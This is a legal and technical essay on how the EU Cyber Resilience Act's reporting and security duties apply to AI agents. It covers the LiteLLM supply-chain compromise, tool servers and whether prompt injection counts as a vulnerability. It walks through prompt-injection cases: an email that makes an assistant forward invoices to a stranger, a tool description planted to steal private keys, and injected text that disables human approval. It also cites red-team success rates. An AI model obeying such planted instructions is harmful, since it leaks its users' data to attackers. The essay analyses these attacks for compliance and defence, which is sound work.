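LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Checking whether a product called the vulnerable function, as one would for an ordinary flaw, was therefore little help. An integrator had to find out whether the package had been on its computers at all.

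BerriAI sold an enterprise edition of LiteLLM, which made it a manufacturer. If the theft could have put malicious code into that edition or its customers' systems, the current rules would have required BerriAI to send an early warning by 25 March, a full notification by 27 March and a final report by 27 April. BerriAI said that the attack had not affected users of its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with component versions fixed in advance. If paying customers used only that image, BerriAI could argue that the incident concerned just the free package, but the argument would fail if the stolen credentials also gave access to the image.

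For the free package, BerriAI would have to report as a steward only from December 2027, and only incidents affecting development systems it provides. Those systems include its build process but not PyPI, because the Python Software Foundation runs PyPI.

Integrators would have had different duties depending on how they installed the package:

- A company that shipped version 1.82.7 in its own product would have had to report a severe incident, since its product contained malicious code.
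- A company that installed it only on a build computer would probably have had to report as well, if that computer held keys for publishing the company's software.
- A company that had fixed LiteLLM at an earlier version, and installed no other copy, would have had nothing to report.

Some products download their dependencies during installation and accept the newest version. The maker of such a product could have shipped clean code in February and still delivered the malicious package to every customer who installed the product on 24 March. That is probably a severe incident too, because installing the product caused the malicious code to run on users' systems. However, if the malicious release does not count as a vulnerability, Article 13(6) would not require an integrator that discovers such a release to warn the maintainer. That would be a strange result, which is a good reason to read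 "vulnerability" broadly in that article.

### Tool servers that the agent connects to while it runs

FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malicious LiteLLM code when an engineer's computer ran out of memory. A code editor had started a tool server, which had downloaded LiteLLM as one of its dependencies. Neither the tool server nor LiteLLM was part of the editor when the engineer installed it.

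Agents increasingly get their tools from tool servers. The program may download a server and start it on the user's computer, or connect to one that another company runs. The CRA has no special category for such tools, and their status depends mainly on who developed the server and who chose it.

The product's maker must report exploited flaws in a hosted tool server if it developed the server and one of the product's functions needs it, because the server then counts as remote data processing. A server that another company offers to everyone does not meet the definition. The European Commission's March draft applies the phrase "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" only to software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) had also argued that general-purpose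 cloud services should not count.

Under the draft, manufacturers should treat a hosted third-party service like a component if the product needs it for one of its functions. In the draft's example, a maker of e-reader software stores customers' books with an outside service. The service is not remote data processing, but the maker has to assess its risks, choose it carefully and protect the connection to it.

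An office assistant that comes connected to another company's mail-search server is in much the same position as the e-reader software. Its maker probably does not have to report an exploited flaw in that server, though this is less clear. The legal definition of a product includes the manufacturer's own remote processing but not other companies' services, and treating a service like a component for risk assessment does not make it one. The maker also usually cannot inspect the server. The argument for reporting is that the draft describes such services as "integrated in the product", and Article 14 covers flaws contained in the product. Even if the maker does not have to report the flaw, it might have to report a severe incident if attackers used the server to read the employees' mail through the assistant.

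Programs that the product downloads while it runs are harder to classify, but one that the maker chose is probably a component. A maker that writes a package's name into the default settings has chosen that program just as it would choose a library. If such programs did not count, a maker could avoid its duties for almost any component by having the product download it at first start. The arguments against counting them are that they were not in the product when it was placed on the market and that the maker has not seen later versions. Makers would be wise to specify an exact version.

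A tool server that the user adds is different. The draft gives the example of a mobile phone network. A phone must be able to connect to the network correctly, but the network is neither remote data processing nor a component, and the phone's maker does not have to examine it. Similarly, an agent that supports the Model Context Protocol must connect safely to tool servers, but its maker does not have to vouch for every server a user might add. The comparison has limits because a phone network does not normally run programs on the phone, whereas a downloaded tool server may have access to all the user's files.

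| Tool server | Probable status | Must the product's maker report an exploited flaw in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged with the product | Component | Yes, if attackers exploit it in the product |
| Downloaded by default while the product runs | Component, though the maker could dispute this | Probably, under the same condition |
| Hosted by the maker and needed for a function | Remote data processing | Yes |
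| Hosted by another company and connected by default | Outside service, which the maker assesses like a component | Probably not, but a resulting attack may be a severe incident |
| Added by the user | Outside the product | No |

Some agents search a public directory and choose tool servers themselves. These servers are probably outside the product, because the maker cannot know which ones the agent will find. But the maker chose to let the agent connect to unknown servers, and the European Commission's draft requires manufacturers to address outside risks through the product's design. If the agent downloads and runs any program it finds without asking the user or restricting the program's access, the missing safeguard is arguably a vulnerability in the agent. Once an attacker has exploited it, the maker would have to report it, even though the malicious program came from someone else.

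## Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability in the legal sense

The CRA does not mention prompt injection. Suppose the attack in the invoice example succeeds against a customer who has the office assistant installed on a laptop. The assistant forwards the customer's recent invoices to a stranger, who uses them for fraud. Whether the assistant's maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours depends on how the CRA's definitions apply to the stranger's email.

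### The argument for reporting

The case for a duty to report has five premises:

1. The attack used a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements.
2. A cyber threat can exploit that weakness.
3. The weakness is contained in this manufacturer's product.
4. There is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it.
5. The actor did so without the system owner's permission.

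The first two premises come from Article 3(40), the third from Article 14(1) and the last two from Article 3(42). If all five are true, the manufacturer must report. They were plainly true of the Lisbon company's file-reading flaw once a stranger had downloaded a password file. Someone could dispute all five in the case of the office assistant. The hardest disputes are about which product contains the weakness and whether the owner had already permitted what the assistant did.

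### Whether obeying a stranger's email is a weakness

The first two premises are easy to establish on a technology-neutral reading. The law firm CMS warns that anyone who uses a model to process documents, emails or web pages exposes it to manipulated content, which can trigger data theft or unwanted tool calls. CMS calls this a vulnerability and discusses it together with the CRA's reporting duty. The news site Forkast lists prompt injection and the hijacking of tool calls as reportable vulnerabilities. It also treats the online endpoints through which programs call a model as products. This is too broad, because a standalone online service is not a product under the CRA.

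The wording of Article 3(40) supports treating prompt injection as a vulnerability. A tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources is a "susceptibility" in the ordinary sense, even if nobody would call it a flaw in the code. Recital 8 describes the CRA's essential requirements as technology-neutral, so it would be odd to read the definitions behind them more narrowly.

The contrary view is that the CRA's definitions were written for faulty code. Mayoral-Vilches supplies some of the history. The Commission published its proposal for the CRA on 15 September 2022, three days after the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection and about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the AI Act. The Commission had already used the phrase "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in its 2020 proposal for the NIS2 Directive. Mayoral-Vilches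 calls prompt injection's fit with the CRA "a real question" and leaves it open.

Other texts also suggest that a vulnerability is a flaw in a product's code. The European Union's Regulation defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code". Recital 68 refers to an attacker who makes use of a "flaw", such as a weakness in how a product checks its users' identity. SAFECode recommends looking for vulnerable code that attackers can reach, but an engineer who does this in the case of the stolen invoices will find none.

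The history is not a strong argument. Legislators often choose broad words because they cannot foresee every kind of attack, and a recital about flaws cannot remove "susceptibility" from the article. Security specialists had also considered the wider idea before the CRA was final. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes AI vulnerabilities from traditional software vulnerabilities, but defines both as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. It includes AI vulnerabilities that arise when a model interacts with other parts of a system.

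A better objection compares the attack with phishing, but the model is part of the product and a deceived employee is not. If an employee believes a fraudulent email and forwards the invoices by hand, nobody says that the mail program has a vulnerability, because the fraud worked on a person and the program carried out that person's command. The objection treats the assistant's model as merely taking the employee's place. However, the manufacturer chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided which actions need confirmation. The manufacturer can change all of these, and customers rely on it to do so.

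The unreliability of an injection gives the manufacturer only a weak argument that it is not exploitable. Article 3(40) requires only that a cyber threat "can" exploit the weakness, and if the same email works on one attempt and fails on the next nineteen, an attacker can send it twenty times.

### How security practice classifies prompt injection

People who catalogue and handle vulnerabilities generally count prompt injection as one, although they disagree about what kind it is. In November 2024, MITRE, which started the CVE catalogue, added a category for it to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness, as a form of command injection. The category, *CWE-1427*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions.

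In early December 2026, the *CWE-1427* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities in the prompt injection category, but not all of them belong there. In one, IBM's operating system IBM i could load a program library from the wrong place. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page, which lists 17 vulnerabilities, includes a similar fault in a Johnson Controls installer. Both look like cases of CWE-427, the category for unsafe search paths, and were probably misfiled through a typing error.

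Some of the best-known injection flaws, however, are filed under categories other than CWE-1427. Through EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an outsider could extract sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user, as The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) explains. Microsoft called it "AI command injection". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish record last changed in August 2025, lists it under general command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record in a European vulnerability database, now lists it under CWE-74, a still broader injection category. The number of entries under CWE-1427 is therefore a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

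Large suppliers often assign the CVE numbers for their own products, as Microsoft, Amazon and GitLab have done for prompt injection flaws. A CVE number is not a legal ruling, but a company that has published one such flaw as a vulnerability will find it hard to convince a market surveillance authority that the next one is not a vulnerability.

Both readings can draw on the position of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C called prompt injection "a new class of application vulnerability" but warned against treating it like SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection, an attack on databases, by using parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all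 the text before it.

David C prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions can induce to act on their behalf. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. (What the CRA requires when no complete fix exists is a separate matter, since nothing in Article 3(40) limits vulnerabilities to those with a fix.)

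OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. Its December 2025 list for agentic applications also begins with goal hijacking, and has separate entries for tool misuse and rogue agents. These are lists of risks, and an agent can go wrong without an attacker, so an entry does not by itself show that something is a vulnerability under the CRA.

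Company policies are less consistent. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports. Of these companies, 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that addressed the matter, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, compared with 91% for flaws described by their effect on security, such as unauthorised access to data. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, in which a user's prompts get around a model's restrictions.

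Piao and colleagues relate this to a disagreement among researchers. Some consider AI flaws special because attackers exploit rules that a model learned from data, not instructions that a programmer wrote. Others look at the outcome, so they consider a flaw that lets a command leak data a vulnerability whether it is in a database or a model. The CRA's definition is closer to the second position because it does not specify how the weakness arose.

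Some maintainers of agent frameworks decline reports about risks that their documentation already describes. In 2025, LangChain's policy usually excluded such reports from its bug bounty. This is a reasonable way to spend a small security budget, but such a policy cannot narrow the legal definition of a vulnerability. A manufacturer that turns away reports of prompt injection may still have to report an attack that uses it, and may learn of the attack later than it otherwise would.

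### Model, framework, tool library or finished product

The assistant's maker must report the weakness only if its own product contains it. David C's account suggests that the weakness is in the model, which cannot tell the employee's request from the stranger's. A model that runs on another company's servers is outside the product, so the maker could accept that the attack exploited a real weakness but deny that its product contains it.

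If the weakness were only in the model, neither the agent's maker nor the model's supplier would have to report an exploited injection under the CRA when customers only reach the model online, since that model is a service. But if the agent shipped with an open model that ran on the customer's laptop, its maker would have to report, because the model would be a component of the product. (The maker might argue that a model's weights are numbers and not "computer code", but they arrive with the code that runs them and do nothing without it.) It would be strange for the duty to depend on the choice between a hosted model and an open one, which CMS maintains has little effect on a company's legal position.

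The better answer is that the finished assistant has its own weakness. A model that follows an instruction in an email only produces text, and the assistant's code forwards the mail. The assistant's maker decided to let one agent both read mail from strangers and send mail without asking the user. A confirmation step, or a rule against sending to new addresses, would have stopped this attack even with the same model. CMS also finds that, with commercial models, the vulnerability typically arises in the integration. Article 14(1) refers to a vulnerability "contained in" the product and does not require the root cause to be there too.

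According to CIRCL's entry, Amazon recorded a prompt injection flaw as a flaw in its own product, the hosted coding agent Kiro Web, and dealt with it there. The flaw let an outsider run commands in a customer's development environment, but only if the agent used certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. CMS warns that a supplier's model update can alter a product's security assumptions overnight, so a product could also acquire such a weakness without any change to its code.

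The weakness is that a stranger's words have the same effect as the employee's, not that the assistant can read and send mail. The maker might still object that customers paid for those functions and that a function cannot be a weakness. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion for avoiding the problem, which is that a model's privileges should fall to a person's level while it processes text from that person. An assistant that applied this rule could still summarise the stranger's email but could not forward invoices while doing so.

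It is harder to say when a framework contains the weakness. MITRE's description of CWE-1427 refers to how products construct prompts, which could cover a framework, since it builds the prompt and runs the tool that the model names. But a general-purpose framework that adds a tool's output to the prompt, as documented, has done what the integrator asked. Its publisher does not know whether the output will be a weather forecast or a stranger's email, or whether the agent can send money. MITRE also notes that an injection through an untrusted outside source may have a root cause other than how the prompt was constructed.

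Similarly, a tool library that reads mail is supposed to return each message as it arrived, and a version that tried to delete everything resembling an instruction would lose much legitimate mail.

Frameworks and tool libraries contain a weakness when one of their own safeguards fails, or when they put outside text in a place reserved for trusted instructions. GCVE's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a failed safeguard in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's open-source tool library. GCVE's *CVE-2026-96893* (2026) concerns the agent functions of GitLab, a software development platform. CIRCL's list has two more examples.

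| Product | What the weakness was | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents Tools before 0.8.0 | Injected text could set a parameter that switched off human approval | Run operating system commands |
| Vikunja's veans tool before 2.7.1 | Project titles and tasks appeared unchanged among a coding agent's trusted instructions | Change a developer's files or run commands |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix before 2.53.0 | The agent accepted untrusted documents together with trusted data | Inject instructions through those documents |
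| GitLab EE, several versions | The software did not neutralise special elements when it built the agent's conversation | Cause commands to run in another user's name |

In all four cases the supplier could correct its own code without waiting for a better model. These flaws are therefore vulnerabilities of the framework, library or platform even on the narrow reading, under which only faulty code counts. One attack can exploit weaknesses in two products, for example when an integrator gives an agent more permissions than it needs and the tool library's approval step fails. Each manufacturer then has to check its own product.

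This result is fairly favourable to publishers of open-source frameworks, who have nothing to report when an attack only takes advantage of the tools and permissions that an integrator chose. It also keeps the number of reports down. If the assistant's weakness is that it forwards mail without confirmation, a second email with different wording exploits the same vulnerability, which the maker has already reported. If every successful wording counted as a separate vulnerability, the maker might have to report dozens.

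### Proof that someone attacked the product

Models also make mistakes without being attacked, so a log entry showing that the assistant forwarded some invoices is weak evidence of prompt injection. The injected text is much better evidence. If the stranger's email is still in the mailbox and the assistant sent the invoices to the address in it, the maker can have little doubt about what happened. If the instruction was on a web page that the attacker has since changed, and the product kept no copy of the prompt, there may never be reliable evidence. David C recommends logging enough to detect such attacks, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call.

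An engineer who repeats a prompt injection attack may not get the same result, because a model's output varies. MITRE advises testers to run the same test several times for this reason. One failed attempt does not show that the attack never worked, and Article 3(42) does not require the manufacturer to reproduce the attack.

The CRA does not define "malicious actor", so it can also be uncertain whether the person who wrote the text was one. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant probably qualifies, because they are secretly manipulating someone else's system for personal gain, though an authority may have little interest in the report. A line on a public profile that asks automated recruiters to reply in verse is probably just a joke.

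Public records contain few signs of exploitation so far. None of the vulnerabilities that vuln.today counts under CWE-1427 is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak or the flaws in Strands and GitLab. But CISA made each of those assessments within days of publication, so they don't cover later attacks. An injection against one company's assistant may also never receive a CVE number.

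### Permissions the owner had already given

The assistant logged in with the employee's credentials and used a forwarding tool that the employer had allowed. In the Langflow attacks, by contrast, strangers ran code on servers where they had no rights. The assistant's maker can therefore argue that the system owner had permitted the action that caused the harm, so nobody exploited anything "without permission".

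The test under Article 3(42) is whether the owner permitted the malicious actor to exploit the vulnerability. The employer allowed the assistant to forward mail for its employees, but that permission did not extend to letting a stranger decide which mail the assistant would forward.

Cross-site request forgery is a close parallel to prompt injection in web security. A malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a transfer request to a bank where the visitor is logged in. The request carries the right credentials, so the bank transfers the money. Security engineers have long treated this as a vulnerability of the bank's website, although the customer's browser was authorized to make transfers. It is an instance of the more general confused deputy problem that David C describes.

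The attacker may even have an account on the system. In the GitLab case, an authenticated user could insert text into an agent's instructions, and the resulting commands ran in other people's names. In the Vikunja case, the attacker was a project member who was allowed to edit task titles but not to run commands on a colleague's computer.

The answer is less clear if the assistant shows the employee the stranger's address and the list of invoices, and the employee clicks "send". The owner still has not given the stranger permission, but the safeguard worked and a person made the decision, so this is ordinary phishing and the product arguably has no weakness. If the assistant asks only "Continue?", the employee cannot tell what they are approving, and the confirmation screen is itself a weakness.

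The manufacturer's argument is strongest when the owner has told the agent to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to install a project by following its documentation, which includes a command that copies the developer's passwords to an outside server. The developer gave the project's maintainers some control over the agent, though not permission to steal passwords. But it is hard to say which commands the agent should have refused, and a developer who ran the same commands by hand would have suffered the same loss. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that its product had no weakness here. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the agent ran such commands without a sandbox and the manufacturer had advertised this as safe.

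A jailbreak usually does not exploit a vulnerability in the legal sense, because exploitation requires acting without the system owner's permission. A person who talks an assistant on their own laptop out of its restrictions is the system owner or acts for the owner. An employee who does the same to their employer's assistant to read colleagues' salaries does not have that permission.

### Five cases

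Suppose an attacker posts text on a public website, and an agent that reads the page runs commands on a customer's server because of a bug in its tool library. The flaw in Strands Agents Tools could have led to this, since the injected text could switch off human approval. The case is reportable even if the CRA covers only faulty code, because a bug let the attacker bypass the approval step. Which companies must report it depends on the rules for flawed components.

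It is arguable whether the forwarded invoices, a permitted but harmful tool call, involve a vulnerability that must be reported. The better reading is that the assistant's maker must report it, because the assistant let a stranger use the employee's permissions, but that the framework's publisher need not. The maker's best defence is that the weakness is in a model outside its product. Even if that defence succeeds, the loss of sensitive data could still require a report as a severe incident. The narrower wording of recital 68 makes this uncertain, but reporting is the safer choice for the maker.

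An attacker can also hide the instruction in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. The description of a harmless calculator might include an instruction to read the user's private keys first and pass them along with the numbers. If the agent's maker packaged that tool server with its product, the poisoned description is contained in the product, and the maker must report once an attacker has used it to steal keys. The attack may also be a severe incident, though an English sentence is "malicious code" only in a loose sense.

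If the user added the server, it is arguable whether the maker has to report. The server is outside the product, so the maker would have to report only a weakness in the agent itself. An agent that asks the user to approve a tool but hides most of its description probably has such a weakness, and so does an agent that accepts a changed description without asking again. If the agent showed everything and the user approved it, the maker has a good case for not reporting.

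A researcher's demonstration with no victim is outside the duty, even if the researcher publishes a working attack, as happened with DeepSeek-Reasonix. EchoLeak is also outside it, since The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use. Whether the CRA covers Copilot at all is a separate question, because EchoLeak's CVE record marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. For customers who use it only through a browser, there is no product under the CRA. But if an installed Office program needs Copilot for one of its functions, Copilot is Microsoft's remote data processing and the CRA covers it along with that program.

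The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities also does not cover an agent's own errors, because no malicious actor is involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish. But users could also manipulate the agent easily, and if a fraudster did so in a real shop, the case would resemble that of the forwarded invoices.

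An error can still be a severe incident in rare cases. The manufacturer must state in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents involve no such act. An agent that deleted a customer's database by mistake could meet the literal test. But Recital 68 again supports a narrower reading, and the CRA is a cybersecurity law, so it probably doesn't cover most such failures.

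## What the law asks when a weakness cannot be removed

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not place products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" on the EU market. Agent makers all know about prompt injection, and none of them has a patch that eliminates it. It probably counts as a vulnerability in the legal sense for an assistant that acts on a stranger's email. If it does, a strict reader could interpret this requirement as a ban on most agents.

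### The argument that nobody could sell an agent

The requirement is in Annex I, Part I, point 2(a) of the European Union's Regulation. The argument for a ban has four premises:

1. A manufacturer may not place a product on the market if it knows of an exploitable vulnerability in it.
2. Any agent that reads text from outsiders and can act is open to prompt injection, and its manufacturer knows this.
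3. Openness to prompt injection is a vulnerability.
4. An attacker can use it "under practical operational conditions", as Article 3(41) requires, because sending an email is enough.

The first premise leaves out the opening words of point 2, under which its requirements apply "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Mayoral-Vilches therefore describes point 2(a) as a minimum protection against known flaws at the time of sale, not a guarantee of security. The European Commission's FAQ also states that products need not be free of all vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on circumstances such as the access an attacker needs and any other safeguards. In the FAQ's example, an attacker can skip a phone's password check only by taking the phone apart and using a laser, so the maker may conclude that the flaw is not exploitable in practice.

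The phone example is little help to an agent's maker, since anyone can send an email, but the reference to other safeguards is more useful. If the office assistant can only summarise mail, a stranger's instruction may distort a summary but cannot make the assistant send invoices. If the assistant asks the employee before it writes to a new address, and shows the address and the attachments, the stranger's email cannot steal the invoices by itself. The model is as easy to confuse as before, but the attacker can no longer use that effectively for theft. The fourth premise is therefore true of only some agents.

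An assistant that forwards documents to any address without asking does not meet that standard. Its maker would struggle to place it on the market after December 2027, unless the risk assessment showed that it handled only harmless data or never received mail from outsiders.

Such a maker might instead try to declare point 2(a) inapplicable, which Article 13(4) allows with a clear justification in the technical documentation. The FAQ's example is a product that has to follow an old interoperability standard with outdated security. Even then, the maker must address the risk another way, for instance by restricting the product to trusted environments. The comparison with an assistant is weak, because nothing requires its maker to let it both read strangers' mail and send messages unsupervised.

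It is also unclear what a manufacturer has to know for a vulnerability to count as known. The industry knows the general problem, but a manufacturer may not know of a particular attack that works on its product. According to Sorena, a compliance vendor, a vulnerability can be known through a researcher's private disclosure, the manufacturer's own tests or prominent press reports, though the manufacturer must still check that it is real and affects the product. A manufacturer whose testers have extracted invoices from the assistant clearly knows enough. One that did not test might avoid such knowledge, but it would breach a different requirement, in Part II of Annex I, to run effective and regular security tests.

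Point 2(a) applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market. If someone invents a better attack a month later, the earlier release was still lawful, and the duties to handle vulnerabilities apply from then on.

### The other security requirements

Several other points in Annex I suit agents better than the rule on known vulnerabilities. None of them mentions agents, but a maker of the office assistant could apply them as follows:

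| Point of Annex I, Part I | Requirement | Possible measure in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Secure default settings | Sending to new addresses is off until the customer enables it |
| 2(d) | Protection from unauthorised access | The agent can open only the folders that a task needs |
| 2(f) | Protection of data, commands and settings from manipulation the user has not authorised | Text in an email cannot choose a tool or a recipient |
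| 2(g) | Data minimisation | The agent loads the printing company's messages, not the whole mailbox |
| 2(j) | Limited attack surfaces | The product leaves out tools that its customers do not need |
| 2(k) | Less damage from an incident | A sandbox contains the agent, and a limit applies to outgoing messages |

Point 2(f) comes closest to describing prompt injection, in which a stranger manipulates the commands that an agent carries out. Point 2(k) requires techniques that reduce the impact of an incident, which makes sense only if the legislators expected some attacks to succeed. This requirement is a good textual argument against treating every remaining weakness as a bar to sale.

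A monetised framework must also meet these requirements, but only in the form its publisher supplies. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of a cryptographic library whose maker must switch off insecure algorithms by default, but is not responsible if an integrator switches them on again. Similarly, a publisher may have to ship its framework with the code-execution tool switched off. An integrator that enables the tool is responsible for the result in its own product.

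Annex II requires the manufacturer to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, so most agents will need a warning about prompt injection. But a warning cannot replace the safeguards, because Article 6 requires a product to be secure when people use it in ways the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A mail assistant, for example, will receive mail from strangers even if the manufacturer advises against it in the manual.

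### How far developers have reduced the risk

A maker's risk assessment needs some estimate of how often attacks succeed, and Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. When it introduced a browser agent in August 2025, it tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without its new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time, a rate it still called a meaningful risk. The attacker in that test could try and combine several known techniques.

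How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent does. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so agents on sale in late 2026 may do better. But an assistant's maker cannot copy a figure from a model's documentation into its risk assessment, because that figure may come from a very different product.

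Figures from a fixed set of attacks can also be too optimistic, because real attackers can adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, special training and changes to the prompt. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

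Another approach limits what an attacker can do if a prompt injection succeeds. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. In the invoice example, one model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the printing company's message, extracts the due date and puts it in the calendar. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the date. A stranger's instruction to forward invoices therefore never reaches the model that chooses the tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending documents to an address that came from an email.

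In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The guarantee is limited to what the rules cover, so an attacker could still make the second model return a false due date. The design is also less suited to tasks that can't be planned in advance. For example, if the employee asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the plan has to come from the email itself.

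Later work has run into the same limit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent writes a complete plan, with alternatives, before it sees any untrusted content. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker who could alter the screen might still steer the agent towards the wrong alternative in its plan.

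Meta's simpler rule, from October 2025, is that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it can access private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The office assistant in the invoice example has all three.

Limits on what an agent can do are also better evidence of compliance than a low attack success rate. If an attack on a mail assistant works once in a hundred attempts, a criminal can send a hundred emails or write to a hundred customers. A maker that can show that an incoming email can never determine where the assistant sends mail has removed one way of stealing documents, however clever the email's wording. Such limits make the product less useful. Annex I does not specify how much usefulness a manufacturer must give up and requires only "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks".

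### What counts as a mitigating measure

Article 14 refers to "corrective or mitigating" measures without defining either. For a flaw like the one in the Lisbon company's builder, the corrective measure is a code fix. For prompt injection, the maker can usually offer only measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful.

Narrower permissions are the most reliable safeguard, because an assistant without a forwarding tool cannot forward anything. Human confirmation protects the user if the screen shows what the agent is about to do, but people who approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them. Filters stop familiar attacks but do worse against an attacker who adapts. New defaults protect new customers, but existing installations may keep their old settings unless an update changes them.

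All four are mitigating measures in the ordinary sense once customers can use them. The one doubtful case is a filter that blocks only the exact wording of the last attack. It hardly mitigates the vulnerability, because an attacker can get past it by changing a sentence.

The classification determines when the final report is due, as it did for the Lisbon company's flaw. Suppose the assistant's maker becomes aware of the invoice theft on 1 March 2027. On 3 March it tells customers how to switch off forwarding, and on 12 March it releases an update that makes the assistant ask for confirmation before writing to a new address. The final report is due on 17 March if the advice counts as a mitigating measure, or on 26 March if only the update counts.

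The 14 days start once a "mitigating" measure is available, so the maker must file a final report even if a complete cure never exists. The maker can describe the confirmation step in the report as its corrective measure, and should explain in the part on severity and impact that the model may still follow a stranger's instructions.

After that report, the authorities may receive little more information about the weakness, because an attacker who rewords the email is still exploiting the same vulnerability. But if the attacker finds a way around the new confirmation step, that failure is arguably a new vulnerability with its own reporting deadlines. Further thefts of sensitive data may also be severe incidents, each of which the maker must report.

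### Remediation without a complete fix

From December 2027, Part II of Annex I requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay". As with point 2(a), the duty depends on risk, because it applies "in relation to the risks posed" to the product. The European Commission's FAQ lists several remedies besides an immediate patch, including advice on workarounds, changes to the manual and instructions for disabling a feature. According to the FAQ, manufacturers should do more when the danger is greater. In its example of a smart home hub that strangers can take over remotely, the manufacturer may have to provide both an immediate patch and guidance.

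The assistant's maker would therefore meet the final report's deadline with a measure that might not meet the duty to remediate. Advising customers on 3 March to switch off forwarding is a sensible start. But if the maker did nothing more, customers who needed forwarding would remain exposed, even though a confirmation step was technically easy to add. An authority could then reasonably find that the maker had not remediated the vulnerability.

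Part II also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. Limiting what an agent can do changes both its security and its functions. The FAQ allows a combined update when the security fix itself alters how the product works, as when a manufacturer closes a vulnerable interface. Removing an agent's permission to send mail fits that example well, but the manufacturer should not add a new calendar view in the same update.

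If the product ships with an open model that follows injected instructions too readily, the model's developer may have no duty to help. According to the FAQ, when a component's developer has no such duty, the integrator must find another remedy, such as disabling the affected function or replacing the component. The assistant's maker could switch to a more resistant model, but would need to repeat its tests because the new model might fail in other ways.

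Part II requires the maker to publish information about "fixed vulnerabilities" once a security update is available. It is unclear whether a vulnerability counts as fixed when the update only makes attacks harder. The better reading is that the maker must still publish what the update addresses, because users otherwise have no reason to install it. In justified cases, the maker may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

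According to the FAQ, manufacturers are expected to withdraw or recall products only in exceptional cases, mainly involving hardware. A software maker can usually disable a dangerous function instead. Under Recital 111, authorities should act against a product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk even if it complies with the Regulation, so careful documentation does not fully protect the maker of a dangerous agent.

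### Cases outside the CRA, and what NIS2 adds

The requirements in Annex I apply only to products that a manufacturer places on the market. Some of the cases they miss come under the NIS2 Directive, which covers organisations:

| Case | CRA | NIS2 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| An installed agent deletes a customer's files by mistake | Usually nothing to report | May cover the customer, if it is a regulated organisation |
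| A company with 200 employees offers an agent only through the browser | No product | Covers the company as a cloud provider |
| A start-up with 20 employees and a small turnover offers the same service | No product | Usually does not cover the start-up |
| Users download a free tool library that has neither a manufacturer nor a steward | No duties for the project | May cover organisations that use the library, but not the project |

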